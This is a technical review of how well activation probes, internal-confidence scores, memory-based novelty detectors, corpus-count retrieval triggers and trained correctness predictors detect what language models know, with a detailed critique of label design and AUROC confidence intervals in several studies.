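Distinguishing celebrities from invented people is easy. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses a harder test, with 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of popularity on Wikipedia, and 240 invented ones. The models came from the Bielik, PLLuM, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, the first two of which are adapted to Polish.

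For the largest model in each family, a probe separated real from invented entities with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, while concentration scored 0.66 to 0.75. A simple classifier that used only the spelling of the name reached 0.786, higher than concentration on all four models. On Bielik 11B, concentration also lost its advantage over semantic entropy, with scores of 0.746 and 0.750. Its near-perfect results in the first study therefore seem to depend heavily on using very famous names. The probe is more robust, although spelling may also account for some of its score.

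The new test also measured whether the probe's score rises with the popularity of real entities. The rank correlation was 0.57 for Bielik 11B, but at most 0.11 for the Gemma and Qwen models. Training on Polish text seems to explain the difference. PLLuM's 8-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Polish, and its correlation was 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the original Llama. This increase would be unlikely if the score depended only on the form of the names.

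### Familiar names and wrong facts

The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest Bielik model, while the number of famous athletes the models described fully correctly rose with model size, from 0 to 2, 10 and 19. Brzezinka next tested whether the activations could separate the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong.

The results were inconsistent. For the 11B model, concentration scored 0.68 and a probe scored 0.929, but the probe's score rests on only nine athletes graded as wrong. For the 1.5B model, with 23 wrong and 19 right under the most lenient grading, the probe scored 0.584, worse than a probe trained on shuffled labels.

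Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy did better at predicting correctness, reaching 0.87 for the 11B model. But that figure covers all 126 athletes, including 84 obscure or invented ones about whom the models were almost always wrong. A measure that only recognised the famous names would score fairly well on that set. The 0.87 therefore isn't comparable with the results for the 42 famous athletes, and it doesn't show how well semantic entropy would catch a false title in a biography of Lewandowski.

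Other researchers have found internal signals of wrong answers, but these are weaker than the signals of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat model that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature also activates on phrases like "remains under investigation". In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict errors on medical questions, and the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.86 across four models.

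Some of these medical scores are probably high largely because the researchers pooled four sets of questions with very different error rates. Meditron, a medical model, got 74% of answers wrong on one set of exam questions and 5% wrong on a set of generated questions about research papers. A score based only on which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 on the pooled data, nearly as high as the probe's 0.80. Within the two sets of exam questions, Meditron's probes scored only 0.58 and 0.61. Llama 3.1 8B's results are more convincing, because its probe reached 0.86 and a score based only on the question's set would reach 0.67.

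Vankadaru and colleagues also steered the neurons that best predicted errors. This changed the answers only slightly more than steering random neurons did, and none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant improvement.

### When the signal doesn't lead to refusal

The Bielik models almost never abstained. Another language model checked all 2,520 answers about athletes and found two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer. Two thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented people. Yet a probe could separate the invented athletes from the famous ones almost perfectly in every model.

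The prompt's request for a one-sentence answer may have contributed, but it didn't rule out refusal. With the same prompt, Gemma 4 12B refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Its familiarity signal was somewhat weaker than Bielik's, so a stronger signal doesn't guarantee more refusals. The difference in refusals probably comes from how the developers trained the models to respond.

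The larger Polish test showed the same pattern. Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B never refused in 1,600 answers each. Gemma 4 12B refused in 246 of 400 answers about invented entities and 533 of 1,200 about real ones. Among the real entities, it refused 52–64% of the time for each group of people but only 3% of the time for cities, so some of its refusals seem to reflect caution about describing people, not just a lack of knowledge.

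Familiarity still affects Gemma's refusals. The famous athletes it refused to describe mostly had low familiarity scores. Brzezinka also steered the model along the difference between its average activations for famous athletes and for the others. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering by the same amount in random directions produced no refusals and mostly garbled the text.

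Like the earlier steering of Gemma 2, this experiment doesn't show that natural differences in familiarity have such strong effects. Brzezinka also steered the model while it was writing, not only while it was reading the question.

In other models, a direction that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar entities may not encourage refusal. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that perfectly separated real from invented entities but lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal. When they asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, activations late in the network gave about 99% probability to copying "Nor" from the start of the name. The part of the activations unrelated to the detection direction was about 12 times larger than the part along it. Similarly, *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*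 reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain.

Refusals can be a misleading measure of what a model knows. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether a panel of models recognised people's names, and found that some models often refused while others always produced a confident biography. Judged by refusals alone, the second group would have seemed to recognise everyone, so the test instead checked whether the biography contained a true fact about the right person.

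### Internal Confidence

A developer can use an internal signal even if the model's replies don't reflect it. Chen and colleagues designed a measure called Internal Confidence for this purpose. It requires no training and produces a score before the model writes an answer.

The method starts with the yes-or-no question of whether the model can answer a query accurately. Normally, the model converts its activations into token probabilities only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues also apply this conversion at earlier layers and tokens, which gives a grid of values for P(Yes), each relative to "No". Internal Confidence is a weighted average of these values.

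The weights in Internal Confidence fall quickly with distance from the last layer and the last token. A layer k steps before the last has a weight proportional to exp(−k²), and the same rule applies to tokens. When the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the last layer gets 72%, the one before it 27% and the rest about 1%. The last two layers at the last two tokens therefore supply about 97% of the score, and the middle of the network contributes very little.

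Chen and colleagues tested Internal Confidence on trivia, school science and arithmetic word problems, counting a question as known if the model's greedy answer was correct. Each table cell gives the AUROC for the ordinary P(Yes) first, then for Internal Confidence.

| Model | Trivia | Science | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.53, 0.66 |
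| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.55, 0.67 |

The extra values helped Llama and Qwen, especially on arithmetic, but did almost nothing for Phi. The best result, 0.72, is far below the scores for telling famous names from invented ones, but the tasks aren't comparable because the lower scores measure how well the method predicts factual reliability, not familiarity.

Internal Confidence's main advantage is speed. With Qwen, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that examine a finished answer took 2.5 to 181 seconds. The slower methods were often more accurate. On trivia, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.769 in 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.719 for Internal Confidence. On arithmetic, the probability of the whole answer scored 0.685 and Internal Confidence scored 0.668 in Chen and colleagues' own table, although they describe their method as the most accurate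 on that task.

The best place to read the signal also varies. On TruthfulQA, the ordinary P(Yes) ranked questions worse than chance for Phi (0.396) and Llama (0.433). Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to find a better place in earlier layers. Centring the weights there raised the scores to 0.564 and 0.632, but the method is less appealing if it needs labelled examples for a new kind of question.

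### Access to weights and model size

All these methods require access to a model's activations, which commercial providers rarely offer. Providers could use the methods themselves, but outside users generally have to rely on the model's output.

Activations may add little to error detection once the model has answered. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much they improve on the combined information available without them, including the answer's text, token probabilities and agreement between samples. In one task, two small models had to give catalogue codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error meant a code that didn't exist. Activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.004, but there was little room for improvement, since the code alone gave 0.98 for one of the models. On multiple-choice questions, the gain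 for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.039. The comparison doesn't cover decisions made before the model answers, such as whether to search the web, where activations are probably most useful.

Apart from Claude, which Anthropic studied, the models in these experiments are also small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Developers can't simply move a probe trained on one model to another with different activations, so they would have to train new probes and sort the names into known and novel again.

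## External detectors compared with the model's own confidence

An external detector doesn't need the language model's activations or token probabilities, so developers can attach one to a commercial model and keep it when they switch models. It can also use information that the model lacks, such as a record of what a user has taught the system. Mouchon built such a detector, and it beat the model's own confidence by a wide margin in a direct test. But the labels in that test fit what the detector measures much better than what the model's confidence probably measures.

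### How a memory-based detector works

Mouchon attached the memory to either Qwen2.5-VL 7B or Gemma 4 12B. When a user explains a new concept, the system stores the explanation along with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image. A separate network with fixed weights, called an encoder, produces the embeddings and gives similar inputs similar numbers.

When a query arrives, the detector works in four steps:

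1. The encoder turns the query into an embedding.
2. The detector compares this embedding with the stored ones and keeps the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.
3. It works out how far this best match lies above the average similarity of unrelated concepts, measured in standard deviations.
4. It subtracts the result from 1 to get a novelty score, which Mouchon calls surprise.

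Novelty is 1 − (s − μ) / σ, where s is the similarity of the best match, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between unrelated concepts.

The third step is necessary because the encoder, SigLIP, gives even unrelated pairs a similarity of about 0.72. If the novelty score were 1 minus the similarity, an average unrelated pair would score 0.28 and look familiar. Before Mouchon added the correction, one new image scored only 0.39, so the system treated it as partly familiar and the model began to hallucinate. With the correction, a known concept scores about 0.14 and a novel one about 1.0.

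Those two values don't quite fit the formula. A score of 0.14 would put a known concept's best match only 0.86 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. If the similarities follow a bell curve, about a fifth of unrelated pairs would be more similar than that. Mouchon probably rescales the deviation too, although the paper doesn't mention it.

The system then picks one of three instructions for the model based on the novelty score. Below 0.35, it tells the model that the concept is known, and the model answers from the stored fact. Between 0.35 and 0.65, the model identifies the concept but adds that it is unsure. Above 0.65, the model describes only what it can see, replies that the concept is new to it and asks the user to explain. The system stores the explanation, so the concept gets a low novelty score next time.

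A stored fact also overrides what the model learned in training. After Mouchon taught the system that Mont Blanc is 4,806 metres high, it gave that figure instead of the model's usual 4,810.

All of these scores come from SigLIP. The system uses another encoder, BGE-M3, to match a written question to a stored fact, and BGE-M3 handles rewording much better. The comparison with the model's own confidence also used BGE-M3, so the values of 0.14 and 1.0 and the two cut-offs don't apply to that test's scores.

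### The head-to-head test

In each draw, Mouchon took 30 concepts from a mixed pool of real and invented ones, taught the system 15 of them, and left the other 15 untaught. It then ranked all 30 by each of three measures: the detector's score, the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it knew the answer, and the probability the model gave to "yes, I know" against "no".

Each draw has 15 taught concepts and 15 never-taught concepts, which make 225 pairs of one taught and one never-taught concept. The table gives the average AUROC over eight draws and the equivalent number of correctly ordered pairs per draw, counting ties as half.

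| Measure | AUROC | Pairs out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based detector | 0.966 | 217 |
| Stated confidence | 0.618 | 139 |
| Yes-or-no probability | 0.292 | 66 |

Mouchon concludes that a model's own confidence is unreliable when it matters, so a separate component should decide whether a concept is novel before the model writes anything. The model then can't name something that the detector has flagged. Because the detector writes no text, sampling during decoding doesn't change its score, whereas the model's stated confidence fell to chance level. This approach requires a second encoder, and the whole system needs about 20 GB of memory with Qwen and 30 GB with Gemma.

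If a system has a memory, checking the memory is a more direct way to find out what it contains than asking the model, whatever the test shows. But the detector's decision isn't fully separate from the model, because it reaches the model only as an instruction in the prompt, which the model can disregard.

Mouchon also found a case in which the detector made no difference. When asked for the specific name of an object they couldn't know, the model without a memory and the full system both declined every time.

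### Taught concepts and known concepts

Since "known" means taught in this test, only known concepts have entries in the memory, and the detector just has to look them up. Matching against a plain list of the 15 taught names would score 1.0 on any set of questions that used the same spellings. Embeddings are useful when a user rewords a question or sends a photo, but Mouchon doesn't report how much the test questions differed from the stored text. The 0.966 is good evidence that the lookup works, but little evidence that the detector can tell what a language model knows.

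The model may have judged what it knew from training. The never-taught concepts included people, places and technical items that could have been in its training data, so it may have lost points for correctly recognising places like Hallstatt.

How to interpret the score of 0.292 depends largely on whether the stored explanations were in the model's prompt when it rated its confidence, which the paper doesn't specify. If they were, the labels were fair and the score would be a serious failure, because a model that has just been given a definition should be more likely to answer that it knows the term. Kadavath and colleagues found this effect when they put a relevant article before a question.

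If the prompt didn't include the explanations, the model had no information about which concepts Mouchon had taught. Its confidence should then have scored about 0.5, however well it reflected what was in the weights, unless the two groups of concepts differed in some other way.

### Why the yes-or-no score fell below chance

Mouchon attributes the low score to the model claiming to know invented concepts as confidently as real ones, but equal confidence in both groups would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The score of 0.292 means that the model was more confident about the never-taught concept in about 71% of pairs, with ties split evenly. Something must have raised the model's confidence in the never-taught concepts or lowered it for the taught ones.

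Several things could have done this. All of them are inferences, since Mouchon's experiment doesn't test any of them.

The taught group may have contained more concepts that were missing from the weights than the never-taught group did. That would be a natural design, because there is little point in teaching a model concepts already in its weights. If the yes-or-no score tracked parametric knowledge perfectly, it would give one high value to every concept in the weights and one low value to every other concept. With a share a of the taught concepts and a share b of the never-taught ones in the weights, AUROC = ½ + (a − b) / 2. If the weights held 5 of the 15 taught concepts and 11 of the 15 never-taught ones, the AUROC would be 0.30. A score that tracked parametric knowledge perfectly could therefore have produced almost exactly the result that Mouchon reports.

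This explanation has two weaknesses. First, it requires the groups to come from different lists, because if Mouchon had assigned concepts at random, so large an average imbalance over eight draws would be very unlikely. Second, the same imbalance should also have lowered the score for stated confidence, which was 0.618 on the same concepts. One prompt asked about knowing the answer and the other may have asked about knowing the concept, but it isn't obvious why that difference would put their scores on opposite sides of 0.5.

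An explanation based on the first word of the reply fits both results better. If the stored fact was in the prompt, the model might have started its reply with that fact ("Hallstatt is a village…") instead of "Yes". A score based on the raw probability of "yes", not divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", would then be lower for the taught concepts in particular. The written rating wouldn't be affected, because it doesn't depend on the first word.

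The questions may also have differed in difficulty. Those about taught concepts may have asked for unusual details, such as a corrected altitude, while the others asked something more general. Or the code may contain a mistake, such as a reversed sign or counting "Yes" and "yes" as different words.

Reversing the yes-or-no score would raise its AUROC to 0.708, above stated confidence but still far below the detector. Someone would have to repeat the test on new concepts to learn whether the reversal is a stable property of the model or specific to this pool.

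### A control that would decide

Each concept needs one label for whether the system was taught it and another for whether the untaught model can recall it. To get the recall label, a researcher could ask the model about each concept in several phrasings before teaching anything, and grade the answers. The researcher would then teach a random half of the concepts the model can recall and a random half of those it can't, which gives concepts with all four combinations of the labels.

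| | Untaught model can recall it | Untaught model can't recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Mont Blanc | "Entermolecule chemistry", once a user has defined it |
| Never taught | Hallstatt | The "Delta Air train crash" |

Because the taught concepts are chosen at random, neither group can have systematically more famous names. Each measure can then be scored against both labels. Another label, whether the whole system can answer from either its memory or its weights, is closer to what a user cares about.

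The next table shows what error-free measures would score with ten concepts of each kind.

| Measure | Taught or not | Recallable or not | System can answer or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect memory lookup | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Perfect knowledge of the weights | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| High if either one is high | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The lookup's AUROC is 0.83 because the system can answer questions about 30 of the 40 concepts, and the lookup ranks only 20 of those above the ten unanswerable ones. The other ten, which are stored only in the weights, tie with the unanswerable ones, so the AUROC is 20/30 + ½ × 10/30. A perfect detector of one kind of knowledge can therefore look useless or mediocre, depending on which label it is scored against.

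The researcher should measure the model's confidence twice, once with the memory hidden and once with it in the prompt. If the yes-or-no score stayed below 0.5 against the recall label with the memory hidden, the model would be more confident about things it can't recall than about things it can, which is worse than Mouchon claims. If the score rose well above 0.5, the labels would be the most likely cause of the 0.292. If it dropped only when the memory was visible, the cause would probably be how the model begins its replies.

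Under Mouchon's cut-offs, a photo of Hallstatt that resembles nothing in memory would score above 0.65. The system would then instruct the model to reply that the place is new to it, even if the model could have named the village. That may be the right behaviour for an assistant that should discuss only a user's own belongings or a company's own products, but it would keep a general assistant from using most of what the model learned in training.

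### What a memory misses

The detector can also miss a concept it should catch. When Mouchon's cautious text lookup misses a paraphrase, the model answers from its general knowledge. Someone who has taught the system that Mont Blanc is 4,806 metres high might ask about "the tallest peak in the Alps" and get 4,810 again. With an invented term, the model has no general knowledge to use and may make something up.

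Such misses seem uncommon when questions stay close to what the user taught. After Mouchon taught the system fifty facts, moved them to its long-term store and cleared the conversation, the system still answered 99.2% of questions about them correctly.

A looser match would catch more paraphrases but would also confuse similar concepts. If a user had explained one train crash, a question about a different one might retrieve the wrong explanation. The detector scores familiarity, so it also can't protect users from false explanations. If someone teaches the system a false altitude for Mont Blanc, the mountain gets a low novelty score and the model gives the false figure with confidence. A concept also gets a low novelty score when the memory holds one fact about it and the user asks for another.

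### Searching a corpus or the web

Other external detectors, such as searching a large body of text, don't depend on anyone having taught the system. A search shows whether a concept appears in the written record, and Jung and Gonen used this method to decide that their invented concepts don't exist. But a search doesn't show whether a model knows the concept. It can confirm that a rare disease is real, for example, while the model may have learned nothing about it. Jung and Gonen also point out that searches in languages other than English may find too little, so a system that relied on them would decline to discuss things that exist.

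An exact search misses spelling variants, while a search that includes them also returns false matches. Jung and Gonen inspected 42 invented concepts that had a variant in their corpus, and in 13 cases the variant didn't name the same concept.

Counting matches gives a finer score than checking whether any exist. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts from the four trillion tokens that OLMo 2, an open model family, was trained on. Before the model answers, the system counts how often the names in the question occur, and it fetches documents if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, it extracts the claims in each sentence and counts how often the two names in a claim appear near each other. If they never do, the system searches for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

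In one example, the model named the wrong director for a film. A competing method based on the model's own uncertainty gave the wrong name low uncertainty, but the film and that director never appeared together in the corpus.

With the smallest OLMo 2 model, the system answered 32.7% of multi-step questions exactly right, compared with 25.3% for the best competing method and 20.1% without any documents. The name count alone scored 27.6%, while fetching documents for every question scored 23.7% and required more searches. Min and colleagues also used the OLMo counts as a stand-in for GPT-5-chat's unpublished training data. GPT-5-chat then scored 59.7% on the same questions, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative.

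*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often short word sequences from questions and answers occurred in the training data of RedPajama, an open model. For questions without a supporting passage, the counts for the question's wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the mean log-probability of the answer did better on every dataset. Adding counts to log-probabilities raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on trivia from 77.3% to 78.1%, which is less than the variation between runs. These results are close to the opposite of other researchers' conclusion that corpus counts are fundamentally more reliable than a model's own signals.

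Zhang and colleagues scored the ranking directly, while Min and colleagues scored the final answers, which also depend on how well a system words its searches. Their system builds its own search queries, so some of its lead over other methods may come from those queries rather than from detecting gaps in knowledge. However, counting names and pairs of names is probably more informative than counting all short sequences, many of which are stock phrases like "which of the". The results from Min and colleagues are good evidence that corpus counts help to decide when to search, but they don't establish that the counts rank a model's knowledge better than its own confidence does.

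Min and colleagues acknowledge that the count can fail in three ways. It misses aliases, so it treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different places. It isn't useful for people or events newer than the corpus. And two names can appear together even when the claim about them is false, since a page may mention a film and a director for unrelated reasons.

Averaging the counts can also hide a novel concept. Suppose someone asks how hospitals in the United States use "entermolecule chemistry". If the invented term occurs zero times and the country's name ten million times, the average is five million, far above the threshold, so the system fetches nothing before answering. The later check on pairs of names might still catch the fabrication. Using the lowest count instead would avoid the problem but trigger more searches.

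### Borrowing another model's confidence

GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available in 2023, so Shrivastava and colleagues used those of Llama 2 70B instead. Both models answered each multiple-choice question separately, and Llama's confidence in its own answer was used as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer. The method ignores which answer GPT-4 chose, so it doesn't account for disagreement between the two models.

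Llama's probabilities were slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence at separating GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.657 against 0.646. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.699, and most of that gain came from breaking ties among the many questions that GPT-4 rated 0.9. For GPT-3.5's answers, Llama's probabilities scored 0.708, while GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely above chance at 0.514.

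Shrivastava and colleagues think borrowing another model's confidence works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with that of the smaller Llama 2 13B. So the borrowed score mostly measures shared difficulty. It would fail where the two models' knowledge differs, for example on a rare concept that only the larger model had learned or an event covered only in the newer model's training data. The method is better suited to invented concepts, which are novel to both models, but only if the model supplying the score is less confident about them.

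In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can judge itself better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage. But this is weak evidence, because predicting success every time would have been about as accurate, since Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly.

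When Xiao and colleagues made the answer visible, Qwen predicted the correctness of both its own and Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded answers from eight models. It ranked Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on that model's answers. Training on other models' graded answers therefore helped in judging this model, but it helped less with new kinds of question.

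### Predictors trained on graded answers

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to commercial models by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The predictor reads a question and an answer, usually with labels identifying the benchmark and the model that answered, and returns a probability that the answer is correct.

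The detector needs only the text of one answer. On 1,953 new responses, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose responses weren't in its training data, and was 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the detector was trained.

Part of the predictor's pooled AUROC of 0.863 comes from identifying which benchmark a question belongs to. The models got 85% of answers right on one benchmark and 17% on another, so a score that reflected only the benchmark would still rank many correct answers above incorrect ones. The predictor's AUROC averaged 0.793 when calculated separately for each benchmark. When the predictor wasn't given the benchmark and model labels, its pooled AUROC fell to 0.813.

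Hayes and colleagues checked whether the predictor relies only on the difficulty of the question, using 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others didn't. When they compared only answers to the same question, the predictor scored 0.726. A predictor that ignored the answer would score 0.5. Adding or removing phrases like "I think" barely changed the predictor's overall score, so it wasn't just detecting hedging.

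The predictor's lead over stated confidence is harder to interpret, because GPT-5.2's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.637 in this test, but Dai and Wang measured 0.88 for the same model with different questions and prompts. The lead would probably be much smaller on their questions.

A predictor of this kind also measures factual reliability, not novelty. It scored 0.773 on 120 responses from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is the closest of its benchmarks to a test of recall. Its training benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, images and general facts, so they contain few questions about things that don't exist. A fluent paragraph about an invented disease may resemble the correct medical answers the predictor was trained on.

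The predictor also cannot act as a gate before the model writes, as Mouchon's detector does, because it needs an answer as input. Hayes and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect during training, so if a model correctly replies that it has no record of the "Delta Air train crash", the predictor will probably give the reply a low score. This does no harm if a low score leads to a web search. But a system that responded by asking the model to try again could replace a correct abstention with an invented accident.

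## How resampling changes the results

Mouchon reported an AUROC of 0.966 for the memory-based detector, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.024 over eight draws. A sound method for computing 95% confidence intervals produces intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The required width depends on what changes between repetitions.

### Four sources of variation

An AUROC can change between runs because the researcher tests different concepts, the model samples different words, or someone rewords the prompt. It can also be too high if the researcher tried many layers or settings and reported the best result.

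*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the effects of concepts and sampled words for ordinary accuracy tests, where questions take the place of concepts. It treats the n questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. If the model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score is (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n, where x is the model's long-run score on a question and σ² is the variance between its attempts at that question.

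Sampling more attempts per question reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. If the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one attempt, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from the choice of questions data noise and the variance from the model's answers prediction noise, and notes that rerunning a fixed set of questions measures only prediction noise.

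Greedy decoding removes prediction noise, but it doesn't necessarily make the result more precise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With greedy decoding, the model is always right on questions where that chance is above one half and always wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance from sampling one answer per question.

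| Repetition | Variation it captures |
|---|---|
| Testing entirely new concepts | Concepts, plus sampled words if decoding is random |
| Drawing again from one fixed pool | Part of the variation between concepts, plus sampled words |
| Rerunning the same concepts with a new random seed | Sampled words only |
| Bootstrapping the tested concepts | Concepts and sampled words together |
| Rewording the prompt | Prompt wording |
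| Shuffling the labels and choosing the layer again | Luck from choosing among layers or settings |

The bootstrap captures the randomness from sampling words because each concept's score already includes some of it. The bootstrap can't separate this randomness from the variation between concepts.

### The standard error of an AUROC

The 15 taught and 15 never-taught concepts in one of Mouchon's draws make 225 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If the model gives one novel concept a very high rating, most of the 15 pairs that include it are ranked incorrectly. Treating the pairs as independent would give the stated-confidence score of 0.618 a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.03, but the actual standard error is about three times as large.

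Hanley and McNeil's formula accounts for the shared concepts:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of known concepts, and n₀ is the number of novel ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random known concepts both score higher than a random novel one, and Q₂ is the chance that a random known concept scores higher than two random novel ones. When only the AUROC is available, researchers use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

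At an AUROC of 0.618, Q₁ is 0.447, Q₂ is 0.472 and A² is 0.382. With 15 concepts on each side, the numerator is 2.41. Dividing it by 225 gives 0.0107, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.10.

| AUROC | Standard error, 15 against 15 | 95% range for one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.90 to 1 |
| 0.618 | 0.10 | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.107 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.292 | 0.096 | 0.10 to 0.48 |

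A useless measure can therefore score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71 on a single draw. If Mouchon's yes-or-no score of 0.292 came from a single draw, it would be right at the edge of that range.

Uneven groups make the estimate less precise. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, uses the formula to plan for 41 patients who improve quickly and 152 who don't. At an expected AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is 0.047. Splitting the same 193 patients evenly would lower it to 0.035. This matters for tests that label concepts by whether the model answered correctly, since a strong model may get only a few wrong.

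### Eight draws from one pool

If every draw used 30 new concepts, averaging eight draws would divide the standard error by √8. For the detector, this gives 0.035/√8 = 0.012, and multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of ±0.024. Mouchon reports the same interval, but justifying it would require 240 different concepts. Mouchon took all eight draws from one pool, and the paper doesn't give the pool's size.

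Suppose the pool held 30 concepts for the taught side and 30 for the other side, and each draw used half of each group. Any two draws would share about half their concepts. After eight draws, a given concept would have a 1 in 256 chance of never having appeared. Further draws would only reshuffle concepts the researcher had already tested.

As the number of draws grows, their average AUROC approaches the AUROC for all 900 pairs in the pool. A researcher could get the same figure for stated confidence by testing all 60 concepts once. But the pool is a small sample of the concepts people might ask about. At an AUROC of 0.618, a sample with 30 concepts of each kind has a standard error of 0.073, and more draws from the same pool can't reduce it.

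| Draws from a pool of 30 and 30 | Interval suggested by the spread between draws | Interval for new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.05 | ±0.15 |
| 100 | ±0.014 | ±0.14 |
| 1,000 | ±0.005 | ±0.14 |

Increasing the number of draws from eight to 1,000 would make the error bar almost invisible on a chart, but it would add little information about new concepts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that fixed pools have a large effect in real evaluations. One of the tests uses GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school arithmetic problems from templates. The spread of scores on 100 problems was 3.52 times as large when the problems came from ten templates as when they came from 100. A textbook formula that assumes an endless supply of templates predicted 2.77.

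Most of the error came from the draws with 100 templates. They used up much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at one level of difficulty, so their scores varied less than the formula predicted. Qiu corrected for this by multiplying the variance between templates by 1 − t/T when a draw takes t of T templates, which raised the prediction to 3.49.

For a draw of 15 concepts from 30, this factor is one half, so the variance between draws is only about half of what new concepts would produce. The smaller figure is right for conclusions about those 30 concepts alone, but users need the larger one because they will ask about other concepts.

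Readers can't infer the size of the pool from Mouchon's ±0.024. A pool of 30 and 30 would have produced an interval of about ±0.02, and a spread estimated from eight values is too imprecise to distinguish the two intervals. Eight values also require a larger multiplier than 1.96, usually 2.36. If Mouchon used 1.96, the interval should have been ±0.029. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* raises this problem with small samples.

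The detector's lead over stated confidence is too large for resampling to overturn. With a pool of 30 and 30, the AUROC for new concepts would be at least 0.91 for the detector and at most 0.77 for stated confidence. Even with a single draw, the gap of 0.35 would be about three standard errors. More draws can't resolve the doubts about this comparison, which concern what its labels mean.

Whether stated confidence beats chance depends more on the pool. With eight separate sets of concepts, the interval around its score of 0.618 would run from 0.55 to 0.69, which excludes 0.5. With a pool of 30 and 30, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.77, which includes 0.5, so the rating might carry no information. The yes-or-no score would stay below 0.5 in both cases.

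### The bootstrap and its limits

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the scores, without assuming a formula for Q₁ and Q₂. Software picks concepts at random from those tested, allowing repeats, to make a new list of the same length. It computes the AUROC of that list, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A stratified bootstrap resamples the known and novel concepts separately, so every list has as many of each as the original.

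Brzezinka computed bootstrap intervals from 10,000 stratified resamples. For the smallest Bielik model, the concentration of activity separated 42 famous athletes from 42 invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946 and an interval of 0.887 to 0.988. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of 0.895 to 0.997. The two intervals have nearly the same width, but the bootstrap interval extends further below the AUROC than above it, as expected for a score that can't exceed 1.

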